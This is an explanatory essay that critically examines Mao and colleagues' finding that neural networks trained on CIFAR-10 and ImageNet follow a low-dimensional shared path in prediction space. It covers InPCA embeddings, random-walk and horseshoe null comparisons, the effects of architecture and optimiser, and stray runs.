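Whether a set is low-dimensional also depends on the distance used. The set of all coins needs exactly two coordinates under isKL, but Teoh and colleagues' calculations suggest that it needs infinitely many under InPCA, of steadily decreasing size. The isKL guarantee is of little practical help for neural networks, because on CIFAR-10 it says only that no more than 900,000 coordinates are needed, which is several times the number of checkpoints. But when Mao and colleagues tried isKL on a smaller set of networks, its first three coordinates had a slightly higher explained stress than those of InPCA.

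## What the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments found

For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues chose six networks that can fit all 50,000 training images under most training methods. One is fully connected, so every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Two are convolutional networks, which slide filters across the image. AllCNN has five convolutional layers, and ConvMixer uses filters that cover large areas. Two are residual networks of the same design, one small and one large. The last is a vision transformer (ViT), which uses self-attention to relate patches of 4 × 4 pixels.

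| Network | Weights (millions) | Median training error | Median test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3.8 | 1.5% | 39.7% |
| AllCNN | 0.4 | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| Small ResNet | 0.3 | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| Large ResNet | 43.9 | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| ConvMixer | 0.6 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| ViT | 9.5 | 0.3% | 32.7% |

All six typically fit the training images almost perfectly, but the worst misclassifies four times as many new images as the best. This difference makes the agreement between their paths more interesting.

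Mao and colleagues trained each network with three optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is plain gradient descent on random batches, SGD with Nesterov's acceleration carries part of each step into the next, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight. The batches had 200, 500 or 1,000 pictures, with larger steps for larger batches. Some runs used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and some used augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training pictures. Most runs lasted 200 epochs. They saved about 70 checkpoints per run, more often at the start, when the predictions change fastest.

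The experiment produced 151,407 checkpoints from 2,296 "configurations", but runs that differ only in the random seed that sets the starting weights count as separate configurations. With ten seeds per recipe, there are between 230 and 312 distinct recipes, or at most 52 for each network. Every run also draws its starting weights from the default scheme in PyTorch, a standard software library, and checkpoints saved a few updates apart in one run are bound to be close together. The experiment is still large, but the number of checkpoints is a poor measure of its variety, which comes from six networks and a few dozen ways of training each.

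### The runs they left out

Mao and colleagues started 3,120 runs, 520 per network, and dropped 824 of them (26%). In the appendix text, they attribute this to numerical errors during training, while in the caption of the accompanying chart they describe the dropped runs as ones that never improved on 90% error, the error rate of guessing among ten classes. Both could be true of the same runs, since a network whose weights overflow can no longer classify anything.

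Runs that overflowed had to be left out because they have no probabilities to plot. But runs that produced valid, useless predictions do have a place in prediction space, perhaps far from the others, so leaving them out could make training look more uniform than it was. Runs were also lost unevenly across architectures. The remaining data contain fewer ViTs and large ResNets than other networks, so these two have less influence on the InPCA axes.

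The finding is therefore that networks which succeed in fitting CIFAR-10 get there by nearly the same route. Where failing networks go remains an open question. The selection did not remove every run that fit poorly, however. A quarter of the remaining ViT runs had training errors above 18.6%, and a few runs were still at 90%.

### The ImageNet runs

The ImageNet experiment was much smaller. It compared two residual networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, ViT-S. Mao and colleagues used five seeds for each ResNet and three for the transformer, and saved 61 checkpoints per run, for a total of 792 points. To keep the computation manageable, they measured distances on 50,000 of the 1.28 million training images. Each image has a predicted probability for each of 1,000 classes, so this prediction space has about 50 million dimensions.

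On ImageNet, each network was trained with only one recipe. The ResNets trained for 40 epochs using SGD with Nesterov acceleration, while the transformer trained for 200 epochs using a variant of Adam and heavier augmentation, which included blending images and their labels. If the transformer takes a different path from the ResNets, the difference could come from the architecture, the optimiser or the augmentation, and these experiments can't separate them. They do show that the CIFAR-10 pattern isn't confined to small images and ten classes.

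None of these networks fitted the training data completely. Their median training errors were between 16% and 23%, and their trajectories ended at a progress of about 0.9.

The start was irregular too. Before training, a ResNet-50's distance from ignorance was 0.91 times the distance between ignorance and truth. Mao and colleagues traced this to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using running averages. PyTorch starts these averages at default values, and until they have adjusted to real images, the signals in the last few layers are very large and the network is extremely overconfident. The averages settle within five to ten updates. Passing a few batches through the network before training also fixes the problem, but Mao and colleagues discovered this after finishing the ImageNet runs, so they left the first checkpoint out of the plots. This seems fair,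 since the overconfidence comes from the averages and not from learning. Still, for some common networks, the claim that every run starts near ignorance depends on correcting the averages or leaving out the first checkpoint.

### How few coordinates

Explained stress, the share of the centred distance table that the leading coordinates reproduce, was high in each case:

| Data | Checkpoints | Dimensions of prediction space | Three coordinates | Fifty coordinates |
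|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training pictures | 151,407 | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test pictures | 151,407 | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training pictures | 792 | 49,950,000 | 84% | 96% |

The fifty coordinates are most naturally compared with the number of checkpoints rather than the 450,000 dimensions, because $m$ checkpoints never need more than $m-1$ coordinates. Fifty is a tiny fraction of the possible 151,406 for CIFAR-10, but a less striking fraction of the possible 791 for ImageNet. The higher three-coordinate figure for ImageNet doesn't show that ImageNet training is simpler. The thirteen ImageNet runs used only three recipes, so they have fewer ways to differ than the 2,296 CIFAR-10 runs, and fewer differences are easier to fit into three coordinates.

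Mao and colleagues describe the set as "hyper-ribbon-like", with eigenvalues spread over a large range and the first few dominating. The CIFAR-10 figures allow a rough check. In an ideal hyper-ribbon, each further coordinate would cut the remaining error by the same proportion. On the training pictures, the first three coordinates reduce the error from 100% to 24%, or by about 38% each on average. The next 47 reduce it from 24% to 2%, or by about 5% each. So the set has a few wide directions followed by many thin ones that shrink slowly. Since there is no sharp drop after which the rest is negligible, whether to call the set three-dimensional or fifty-dimensional depends on how much detail one wants to keep.

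### The shape of the path

In the three-dimensional plot of the CIFAR-10 training predictions, the runs leave ignorance together, curve away from the geodesic, and come back together as they approach truth. The first coordinate roughly follows the distance to truth, which is half the training loss, so loss accounts for the longest direction of the set. The closeness of the runs in the other directions is more informative, because networks with equal losses could have been spread widely there.

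The runs are close to the geodesic at both ends and farthest from it in the middle. Mao and colleagues suggest that they curve away because networks learn easy images early and confusing ones late. All the architectures curve in a similar way, though they remain distinguishable, and a minority of checkpoints lie far from the rest.

The leading coordinates also capture most of the geodesic, even though no run follows it. The geodesic is the path of a different method, natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for the curvature of prediction space. Mao and colleagues therefore take this result as a sign that the low dimension is not a direct consequence of gradient descent. The evidence is fairly weak, because the geodesic has the same two ends as the successful runs, so much of it would lie along their main direction in any case. They also did not train any of these networks by natural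 gradient descent, so this one idealised curve is the only evidence.

On ImageNet, the two ResNets follow similar paths, the transformer's path looks different, and all three are far from the geodesic. The first three coordinates are all space-like, whereas the second is time-like on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues say this tends to happen when an embedding contains few points. The sign of a coordinate can therefore change with the number of points, so it would be a mistake to read much into it.

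### On new pictures the path branches

The networks never trained on the test images, so their predictions on those images need not converge. Mao and colleagues report that the predictions start within 0.6 of ignorance, which is not very near, since truth is only 1.15 from ignorance. The runs then separate, and their endpoints depend largely on the architecture.

In runs with at most 10% training error, every trajectory ends within 0.02 of truth on the training pictures. On the test pictures, the final distance is as much as 0.58. These distances are half the loss, so a distance of 0.02 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about 96%, as a geometric average over the pictures. At a distance of 0.58, that average is about 31%.

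On the test images, networks of the same architecture mostly follow nearby paths in prediction space. Fully connected networks tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, and convolutional networks tend to classify the same images correctly. The paths of the fully connected networks and the ViTs each split into two branches, one for runs with augmentation and one for those without. Augmentation makes little difference to the convolutional networks, possibly because sliding a filter across an image already makes them fairly insensitive to random crops.

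Networks with equal accuracy no longer necessarily lie close together. Among those that misclassify 30% to 40% of the test pictures, some lie on the main path and others on one of the branches. Fully connected networks in this error range make quite different predictions from one another, while ConvMixers that eventually do well make similar predictions even partway through training. Mao and colleagues suggest that a convolutional design restricts a network to a smaller part of prediction space, on both training and test pictures.

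The claim that networks "lie on the same manifold" therefore holds only in a weaker sense for test data. The networks follow nearly identical paths on the images they trained on, but on test images they follow different branches, and a network's architecture and augmentation help determine which one it takes. The branches together still fit reasonably well into a few coordinates, with an explained stress of 63% for three coordinates and 95% for fifty.

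### Rebuilding the picture from four points

Three coordinates describe so many runs surprisingly well, and Mao and colleagues offer a simple geometric explanation. One direction is the straight line from ignorance to truth. A second is the direction in which the runs leave ignorance, and a third is the direction from which they arrive at truth. If all the runs leave and arrive in similar directions, these three should describe most of their positions.

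They tested this by building an InPCA embedding from only four points: ignorance, truth, and two averages of real checkpoints, one from early in training and one from late, which represent the directions of departure and arrival. To get the average at a chosen level of progress $s$, they gave a checkpoint with progress $t$ the weight $e^{-(t-s)^2/2\sigma^2}$ and took the weighted mean of the predicted probabilities. They set σ = 0.05, which limits each average to a narrow range of progress. A checkpoint whose progress differs from $s$ by 0.05 gets 61% of the full weight, and one that differs by 0.15 gets about 1%.

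Four points have at most three non-trivial coordinates. Mao and colleagues then placed each real checkpoint in these coordinates using only its distances to the four points.

A first trial used AllCNN networks trained with the three optimisers from ten seeds each, and averages at progress 0.3 and 0.7. The four-point embedding preserved the distances between checkpoints about as well as the full one, and the same coordinates were time-like in both. A second trial used all the architectures, with averages at 0.2 and 0.8. It left out checkpoints at a distance of more than 2 from truth, which removed the strays. After the new picture was rotated to match the original, the root-mean-square difference between the two was only 0.06. Both showed the same arrangement, with the ResNets near the ConvMixers and far from the fully connected networks. The three new coordinates explained about as much of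 the pairwise distances as the first eight of the original embedding.

Three coordinates can match eight partly because InPCA chooses its axes to maximise explained stress, which is a different score from explained pairwise distances. The original axes also had to fit the outliers.

The result supports the idea that a common bow away from the geodesic accounts for most of the structure. If each architecture had bowed in its own direction, the averages would have blended those directions, and the three coordinates would have missed much of the differences between architectures. But the result is more a compact description of the data than a prediction, because the two averages come from the same checkpoints that the embedding describes. A harder test would compute the averages from some architectures and use them to place others.

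### Training and test predictions together

Mao and colleagues plotted training and test predictions together for a subset of the CIFAR-10 networks. In this plot, the training and test trajectories lie on similar sets. The test trajectories of AllCNN, ConvMixer and the small ResNet run close together, while those of the fully connected networks and the ViTs are far from them. The same groups appear in a separate embedding of the test predictions.

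Progress towards truth on the training images and progress on the test images were very highly correlated across checkpoints ($R^2$ = 0.99). This is compatible with the branching, because progress measures only how far along the geodesic a checkpoint is, not how far it is from the geodesic. Two architectures can therefore make equal progress on both sets of images and still disagree about the test images they get wrong.

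### What others have repeated

Mao and colleagues posted these results in May 2023, and *PNAS* published them in March 2024. The results cover only image classifiers, the largest of which has 44 million weights. The code and data are public, but no other group seems to have published a rerun of the CIFAR-10 experiment.

Most of the later work comes from the same researchers. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) embedded the CIFAR-10 data again with linear networks added. Two coordinates explained about 71% of the stress, whether or not the linear networks were included. This confirms that the result holds when the mix of networks changes, but it relies on the original runs. Mao's doctoral thesis, *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (2025), restates the finding and collects the group's extensions to other kinds of learning.

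Other groups have used the method without testing the claim that networks share a low-dimensional training path. *Contrastive Learning to Fine-Tune Feature Extraction Models for the Visual Cortex* (2024) uses the same distance and the first two coordinates to map classifiers. Liu and colleagues found that their InPCA plots of a language model's estimates preserved distances about equally well with the Bhattacharyya distance and the Hellinger distance. However, their trajectories show a trained model reading more data with its weights fixed.

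The closest independent parallel is *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025), which compared checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with public training histories, by the probabilities they assign to 10,000 texts. At the end of training, models of the same size with different seeds were about 0.1 bits per byte apart, while models of different sizes were 0.15 to 1.7 apart. So seeds matter little there as well, but size seems to matter more than it did for the two ResNets, at least when comparing final checkpoints instead of checkpoints at equal progress. Kishino and colleagues also had to select their runs, leaving out two of nine seeds because of sudden spikes in the training loss. Their main plots use t-SNE, so they don't show how many coordinates the trajectories need.

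*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also applies ordinary PCA to the pooled predictions of many small transformers during training. It warns that PCA results for data recorded over time need careful interpretation.

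## Whether the method could produce the low dimension by itself

PCA can find a few dominant directions in a path that has none. Each step of a random walk goes in an independent random direction. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so a walk of 1,000 steps spreads over 1,000 dimensions. Yet Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that the first few principal components contain most of the walk's variance. The 76% explained stress on CIFAR-10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the explained stress for random walks.

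### One random walk

With steps of length 1, the positions after $s$ and $t$ steps share only the steps taken up to the earlier of the two times, so their inner product is about $\min(s,t)$. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their steps, which makes the table of inner products very smooth. After centring, its eigenvectors are cosine waves and its eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$. For a long walk, the share of the variance in component $k$ is

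$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first three components therefore contain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, or 83% together. Explained stress squares the eigenvalues, which favours the large ones further:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>3}k^{-4}}{\sum_{k\ge 1}k^{-4}}} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{0.0075}{1.0823}} \approx 92\%.$$

This is well above the 76% that Mao and colleagues reported for the CIFAR-10 training pictures. With fifty coordinates, the random walk scores 99.8% and the networks 98%, so on these scores alone, training looks less low-dimensional than the random walk.

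The same eigenvalues appear in InPCA for an imaginary network that learns one picture at a time, going straight from a uniform guess to certainty on each. Two of its checkpoints differ only on the pictures learned between them, so their Bhattacharyya distance is 1.15 times the fraction of all the pictures learned in that interval. InPCA treats this distance as a squared length. In a random walk, the squared length between two positions also grows in proportion to the number of steps between them, so the two tables of distances have the same form. This network would score 92% in three coordinates regardless of the order in which it learned the 50,000 pictures.

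Chance also produces smooth shapes. The random walk's coordinate $k$ follows $\cos(\pi k t/n)$ over $n$ steps. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the first two coordinates trace a parabola, and other pairs trace looping Lissajous curves. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* therefore warns that a turning point in such a plot may not mean anything. In its own plots, transformers turned away from one solution towards another, and the paper treats the turn as meaningful only because the loss on a separate dataset turned at the same time.

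Statisticians call the arch the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, applied MDS to the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls. They used a distance that is accurate for members who vote alike but levels off for members who rarely agree. MDS produced two horseshoes, one for each party. They then showed that points evenly spaced along a straight line also form a horseshoe under this distance, with a sine wave as the first coordinate and a cosine as the second, so an ordering from left to right is enough to produce the curve.

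The horseshoe remains even though the Bhattacharyya distance avoids the saturation caused by multiplying over thousands of pictures. Diaconis and colleagues point out that much the same curves appear when MDS is given the plain distance along the line instead of the squared distance it expects. A curved trajectory in an InPCA plot is therefore weak evidence that training takes a curved route. The CIFAR-10 plot is not simply a horseshoe of this kind, though, because its second coordinate is time-like and these examples have only positive eigenvalues.

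Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared their walk with the weights of two networks during training, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ResNet's components resembled those of a random walk with a strong drift (a steady push in one direction), which the first component captures. Each comparison followed a single run, whereas the claim in prediction space concerns thousands of runs pooled together, which requires a different calculation.

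### Many independent walks

Two independent walks in a very large space move in almost perpendicular directions, so a direction that describes one does not help describe the other. If many walks start from the same point, each adds its own copy of the large first eigenvalue, and the share of variance explained by the top three components falls from about 26% for ten walks to 2.4% for a hundred. For 2,296 walks, the number of CIFAR-10 runs, the explained stress is below 0.1% with three coordinates and only about 1% with fifty, compared with 76% and 98% for the real runs.

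The weights of real networks behave like independent random walks. When Mao and colleagues applied PCA to the weights of runs that differed only in their random start, the share of variance explained by the top few directions fell in proportion to the number of starts, as it does for independent walks. This is the best reply to the random-walk objection, because weights and predictions both change gradually during training. If gradual change were enough to produce a few common directions, the weights should have them too.

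Independent runs could still share directions if their random movements all favoured the same few. Mao and colleagues show how this can happen in their later analysis of linear models. The labels contribute a common part to the initial errors of two runs. The random starting weights contribute a part that is independent from run to run, but its pattern of strong and weak directions is the same because the inputs determine it. A low dimension that arose this way would be a property of the data and training, not an artifact of PCA.

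### Granting the shared endpoints

Independent walks are too weak a comparison, because networks that fit the training set share an end point as well as a starting point. A better comparison uses 2,296 imaginary runs that share only their start at ignorance and their end at truth. Each run learns one picture at a time, in its own random order.

If one run has learned a fraction $f$ of the pictures and another a fraction $g$, they differ on average on a fraction $f(1-g)+g(1-f)$ of them. With evenly spaced checkpoints, InPCA gives one very large eigenvalue, which corresponds to the fraction learned, and thousands of small ones, which correspond to the separate orders in which the runs learn the pictures. Adding runs increases the large eigenvalue, but it only adds more small ones of the same size. Explained stress uses the squares of the eigenvalues, so the small ones contribute very little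 and a single coordinate already reaches 97%.

An explained stress of 76% therefore cannot show by itself that networks share a path. Explained pairwise distances is a harder measure to satisfy, because the small eigenvalues count in full. These are the scores for the imaginary cases, with the CIFAR-10 test pictures for comparison:

| Paths | Explained stress, three coordinates | Explained pairwise distances, ten coordinates |
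|---|---|---|
| One random walk | 92% | 94% |
| 2,296 independent random walks | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2,296 runs with shared endpoints and random orders | 97% | about a third |
| CIFAR-10 networks, test pictures | 63% | 56% |

The networks have a lower explained stress than the random-order runs but a higher share of explained pairwise distances. This would make sense if the networks shared several directions instead of one. The comparison is rough because the networks' predictions on the test images do not reach the true labels.

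A more direct test is whether runs are closer to the geodesic or to each other. Runs that stray independently from a common line end up farther from one another than from the line. Halfway through, two random-order runs are 0.58 apart, but each is only 0.21 from the midpoint of the geodesic. Real runs are closer to each other than to the geodesic. When Mao and colleagues clustered whole trajectories by their average distance at equal progress, the geodesic was far from all of them, while trajectories of two different configurations were typically about 0.15 apart.

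The deviation from the geodesic is largely common to all the runs, and the shared endpoints do not explain that. If each run learned the pictures in a random order, the average over many runs would give every picture the same probability of a correct label at a given stage, and so would lie exactly on the geodesic. Individual runs would deviate from it, but their deviations would cancel. In the reconstruction from four points, the two averages taken from real checkpoints preserved the layout of the architectures. With random-order runs, the same reconstruction would have placed all the runs on top of one another at each stage. For the deviations to add up, different networks must do better on many of the same pictures at the same stage of training.

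The test images provide a second check, because training does not force the networks to agree on them. The runs end at widely different distances from the correct labels on these images, yet three coordinates still have an explained stress of 63%. The endpoint objection is weaker on test data but still applies, because the networks start in roughly the same place and generally move towards the correct labels.

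Runs that learn different functions can score much lower. The transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* all started from the same weights, but each trained on a different range of tasks, and they learned different functions. The first two components of ordinary PCA on their pooled predictions captured only 27.5% of the variance, whereas one random walk would give 76%. So pooling predictions over training does not guarantee a high score. The low figure is also consistent with the suspicion that the CIFAR-10 score is high in good part because those runs head toward the same predictions.

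An experiment by Mao and colleagues with artificial data separates the movement that runs share from the differences between them. They examined 200 networks at the start of training and again after 0.5% of the epochs, treating each moment separately. Neither set of 200 points was low-dimensional, although the full trajectories were. The random-order example makes this less remarkable than Mao and colleagues find it, because its runs advance together along one direction but differ from one another in thousands of directions. The low dimension may describe the route better than the scatter of networks around it, at least early in training, the only period this comparison covers.

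### What depends on the measure

The choice of score changes how low-dimensional the networks look. On the test pictures, ten coordinates explain 56% of the pairwise distances when the axes come from the test predictions and 52% when they come from the training predictions. A few coordinates are enough to tell roughly how far a network has trained, but telling two similar networks apart may depend on the rest of the distances.

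To see whether the low dimension depends on the Bhattacharyya distance, Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with ordinary PCA, which uses squared differences between the probabilities. Three dimensions then explained 91% of the variance for training predictions and 86% for test predictions. These figures are not directly comparable with explained stress, but they show that the low dimension is not specific to InPCA or its time-like coordinates.

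PCA does change the geometry, however. In the PCA plot of the training predictions, the architectures follow markedly different paths, while in the InPCA plot their paths are close together. The PCA plot also no longer shows the geodesic far from the runs, and the cloud of stray checkpoints disappears. PCA fails to separate networks near the end of training because it treats a change from 98% to 99.9% as tiny. Mao and colleagues call the PCA picture distorted because plain differences in probability do not follow the Fisher information metric. That is a good reason to prefer the Bhattacharyya distance. Still, whether the networks follow "nearly the same path" depends on how distance is measured, and a reader who cared about plain differences in probability could fairly judge the paths less alike.

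Real networks depart from the geodesic whichever measure is used, because the geodesic has zero training error from just after ignorance and the networks do not. Only the size of the gap is open to argument.

Several of the main conclusions do not depend on the plots. Mao and colleagues used the full predictions to compute the distances between trajectories, the clustering by architecture, the spread between random seeds, the distances to the geodesic, progress, and the final distances to truth. None of these would change if the first three coordinates were misleading, though they do depend on the distance chosen. The dimension itself comes from the eigenvalues of the full table, so it does not depend on the plots either, but it does depend on which checkpoints are in the table.

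Checkpoint spacing can matter a good deal. In the transformer study, evenly spaced checkpoints gave fairly different components from checkpoints concentrated early in training. Mao and colleagues saved checkpoints more often at the start, so the 76% figure describes a set of checkpoints weighted towards early training. Their trajectory distances avoid this problem because those are calculated by comparing runs at evenly spaced levels of progress.

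### A test that would settle more

No one seems to have published a direct critique of the prediction-space result or a test of it against a null model. A null model is artificial data that keeps everything except the effect in question. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* cites both the shared manifold and the random-walk result as background but does not test one against the other.

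*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on compressing text for language models, applies a test of this kind to single optimisation paths. It compares the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance with the number needed for a random walk. For models of up to 1.7 billion weights, the real paths needed 82% to 89% as many components as the walk, so most of their apparent simplicity could come from random-walk geometry. For a model with 8 billion weights, the real path needed about 83 components and the walk about 51. A low count can therefore have different explanations, and the comparison with a random walk is needed to distinguish them.

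For the CIFAR-10 networks, shuffling the pictures within each class would give a better null model than a random walk, which is wrong here because it ignores the shared endpoints. For each run, one would randomly reorder the 5,000 airplanes, separately reorder the 5,000 cats, and so on, and apply the same reordering to the predictions at every checkpoint. Ignorance, truth and the geodesic each assign the same prediction to every picture of a class, so the run's distances to them would not change. Neither would its loss curve, its progress or the distances between its own checkpoints. The shuffle would remove only the runs' tendency to learn the same airplanes and cats first.

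Repeating the analysis on the shuffled predictions would require no new training. Explained stress might well stay high, as it does for the random-order runs, so the explained pairwise distances and the distances between trajectories would be more informative. If these barely changed, common endpoints and differences in difficulty between classes would be enough to explain the shared path. If the shuffled trajectories moved much farther apart, the networks' predictions must agree on individual pictures.

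## Which training choices change the path

The distances between trajectories, averaged at equal progress, can show which training choices move a run off the shared path.

Comparing runs at equal progress, rather than after the same number of updates, avoids mistaking a difference in speed for a difference in path. Suppose two runs follow the same geodesic, one covering 1% of it per update and the other 2%. After 50 updates, the first is halfway and the second has reached truth, and the Bhattacharyya distance between them is 0.21. This is more than the 0.15 that typically separates runs with different architectures or training methods. At equal progress, the distance between the two runs is zero.

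### Architecture matters most

Mao and colleagues calculated this distance for the CIFAR-10 runs that reached zero training error, after averaging over the random seeds of each recipe. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest recipes or groups until all of them are in one tree. Recipes that join low in the tree have similar trajectories.

The groups in the tree mostly match the architectures. The convolutional networks, including the ResNets, form one large cluster, and the fully connected networks and ViTs form another. Within each cluster, the average distance between two trajectories is about 0.1. The second cluster is a little surprising, since fully connected networks and ViTs have little in common except that neither slides small filters across the image.

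The optimiser and batch size come next. Convolutional networks trained with Adam follow more similar trajectories than those trained with SGD, with or without Nesterov's acceleration. The optimiser makes little difference to fully connected networks and ViTs, and the small differences within each of these architectures come from augmentation. Weight decay hardly changes the trajectories of any architecture, although runs that use it stop at lower progress.

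Mao and colleagues also report that the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, matters little. Their experiment supports only a narrow version of this claim, because they changed the learning rate and the batch size together. For SGD, they used a learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 200, 0.25 with batches of 500 and 0.5 with batches of 1,000. They kept the ratio fixed because earlier work had found that this limits the increase in test error from large batches. The similar trajectories show that networks follow much the same path when both settings rise in proportion, but not what happens when the learning rate rises alone. They also tested weight decay narrowly, with one nonzero value for each optimiser, which was only 0.00001 for Adam.

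A second analysis gave the same ranking. Mao and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, to predict the distance between two trajectories from the settings of the two runs and their distances to the geodesic. They then measured each input's importance with a permutation test, shuffling its values to see how much worse the predictions became. Architecture mattered most, followed by batch size and optimiser. The result was statistically significant ($p < 10^{-6}$).

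The low $p$-value shows that these inputs carry some information, but it doesn't measure how large their effects are. The ranking also depends on which options the experiment included. The architectures range from a plain fully connected network to a transformer, while the three optimisers are similar and all follow the gradient with modest adjustments. Optimisation could have ranked higher if the optimisers had been more varied.

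### How large the differences are

Mao and colleagues measured the effect of the random seed by averaging the predicted probabilities of all runs with the same recipe at the same progress, then measuring how far each run was from that average. They called this distance the tube width. Its median was about 0.05 throughout training and was similar for every architecture on the training images.

| What is being compared, on the training pictures | Bhattacharyya distance |
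|---|---|
| Ignorance and truth | 1.15 |
| The midpoint of the geodesic and truth | 0.21 |
| Trajectories of two different configurations, typically | 0.15 |
| Trajectories within the convolutional cluster, on average | 0.1 |
| A run and the average of its seeds, median | 0.05 |

If one network gives cat 90% and dog 10% on a picture, and another gives each 50%, the distance between them on that picture is 0.11. Two networks that differed this much on every picture would be about 0.1 apart, as would two that agreed on four pictures in five and made opposite predictions, 90% to 10% and 10% to 90%, on the fifth.

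The tube's width of 0.05 is 4% of the Bhattacharyya distance from ignorance to truth, but that percentage understates how wide the tube is, because the Bhattacharyya distance between nearby points behaves like a squared length. If the difference were spread evenly over the pictures, 0.05 would be an angle of about 18 degrees on each picture's sphere, a quarter of the 72 degrees from ignorance to truth. Runs with different seeds stay close together compared with the size of the space, but they do not follow a single line.

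The tube width measures the distance from a run to an average, so it understates the distance between two runs. The average squared distance between two independent runs is about twice their average squared distance to the mean, which suggests that two seeds are roughly 0.1 apart. The averaged trajectories of two recipes in the same cluster are about that far apart too, so changing the recipe within a cluster moves the average path about as much as changing the seed moves a single run. This supports the claim that most training choices matter little, but the clusters look tidier than they would for individual runs, because the clustering averages over seeds first.

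### Augmentation on new pictures

Augmentation changes the trajectories on the training set only slightly. The effect is clearest late in training, when runs with augmentation spread farther from their average across seeds than runs without it.

Data augmentation has its larger effect on the test images, where the paths of the fully connected networks and ViTs split into two branches, one with augmentation and one without. A network trained on shifted and mirrored copies can end up making different predictions from one trained without them. For the fully connected networks, the two branches also differ in training time, since the runs with augmentation lasted 300 epochs instead of 200.

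When Mao and colleagues repeated the clustering on the test predictions, architecture was still the most important factor. Trajectories were generally farther apart than on the training images, and runs of the same recipe with different seeds drifted slightly farther apart as training went on. The groups of small and large ResNets were harder to tell apart than on the training images.

### Larger networks go further per update

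The large ResNet has about 150 times as many weights as the small one, yet the two follow similar trajectories and differ mainly in speed. After the same number of updates, the large ResNet has made more progress towards truth, whichever optimiser trained it. ResNet-50 likewise got further than the smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and augmentation. These comparisons are by number of updates, and each update takes more computing time in a larger network.

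Progress is a reasonable measure of speed here because it follows accuracy closely. Across the CIFAR-10 checkpoints, it accounts for 95% of the variation in training error and 88% of the variation in test error. The match is weaker near the end of training. At the same low error, the large ResNet has unusually high progress and AllCNN unusually low progress. Some AllCNN runs trained with Adam classify every training image correctly without reaching a progress of 1, because progress also depends on how confident the correct predictions are. Some of the large ResNet's lead in progress may therefore come from greater confidence. The random seed did not affect the rate of progress, and Nesterov's acceleration helped only very early in training.

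Mao and colleagues suggest that if a small network follows the same path as a large one but more slowly, better training might let it reach the same test error. They cite two existing techniques as encouraging: pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, and distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a large one's predictions. They measured the similar paths and the difference in speed but did not train a small ResNet that matched a large one.

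The error rates give reason to doubt that the small ResNet does worse only because it is slower. The median small ResNet gets only 0.6% of the training pictures wrong, so it has little training error left to remove. It still gets 17.6% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 9.6% for the large ResNet. If speed were the only problem, that gap should be smaller by this point. Distillation could still help, but it trains the small network to match the large network's probabilities instead of the data set's labels. The similarity of the two networks' paths towards the labels is not direct evidence about a path towards a different target.

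### The runs that stray

A small share of checkpoints lie far from all the others. Mao and colleagues examined those at a distance of more than 2 from truth, well beyond ignorance, which is at a distance of 1.15. These networks are confidently wrong, giving the correct class a geometric average probability of less than 2%, compared with 10% for uniform guessing.

About 1,500 of the 151,407 checkpoints (1%) are strays of this kind, with an error of 90%, the same as guessing. They come from 370 runs, or 16% of the total, so it is not especially rare for a run to leave the main set briefly. But about 145 of those runs contributed over 85% of the strays, or about nine checkpoints each, while the other 225 contributed about one each.

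About 35% of the strays are early checkpoints from runs that used SGD, with or without Nesterov's acceleration, and batches of more than 500 images. Those runs also had the largest learning rates, so their first steps may have been too big. About 55% are later checkpoints, mainly from runs that used Adam. Most of the strays among the ConvMixers and both kinds of ResNet came from Adam, and no AllCNN strayed. Mao and colleagues speculate that the late strays are connected with Adam's tendency to give worse test errors than SGD on image classification.

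Over half of the straying networks later reached zero training error, and Mao and colleagues conclude that further training brings these networks back to the main set. But nearly half did not recover within the training time, and more training might or might not have helped them. The clustering excludes those runs because it uses only networks with zero training error, and the experiment had already dropped 824 other runs. The finding that the optimiser has a small effect therefore applies only to successful runs. Adam and large batches had a larger effect on whether a run stayed near the main set.

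### Evidence that seeds differ

Research on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) asked why it helps to average the predictions of networks that differ only in their random seed. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and compared the networks' predicted class labels.

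By direct counts of disagreement, checkpoints from one run mostly made the same predictions, while networks from different starting weights differed much more. A t-SNE plot of the predictions from three runs also showed a separate cluster for each run. The plot alone is weak evidence, because t-SNE gives priority to keeping near neighbours together, and successive checkpoints of one run are always near neighbours. Fort and colleagues also altered the weights of a trained network in four ways, for example by randomly switching off some of its units. The altered networks could be fairly far from the original in weight space, yet their predictions stayed close to those of the original run and did not overlap with those of a run with another seed.

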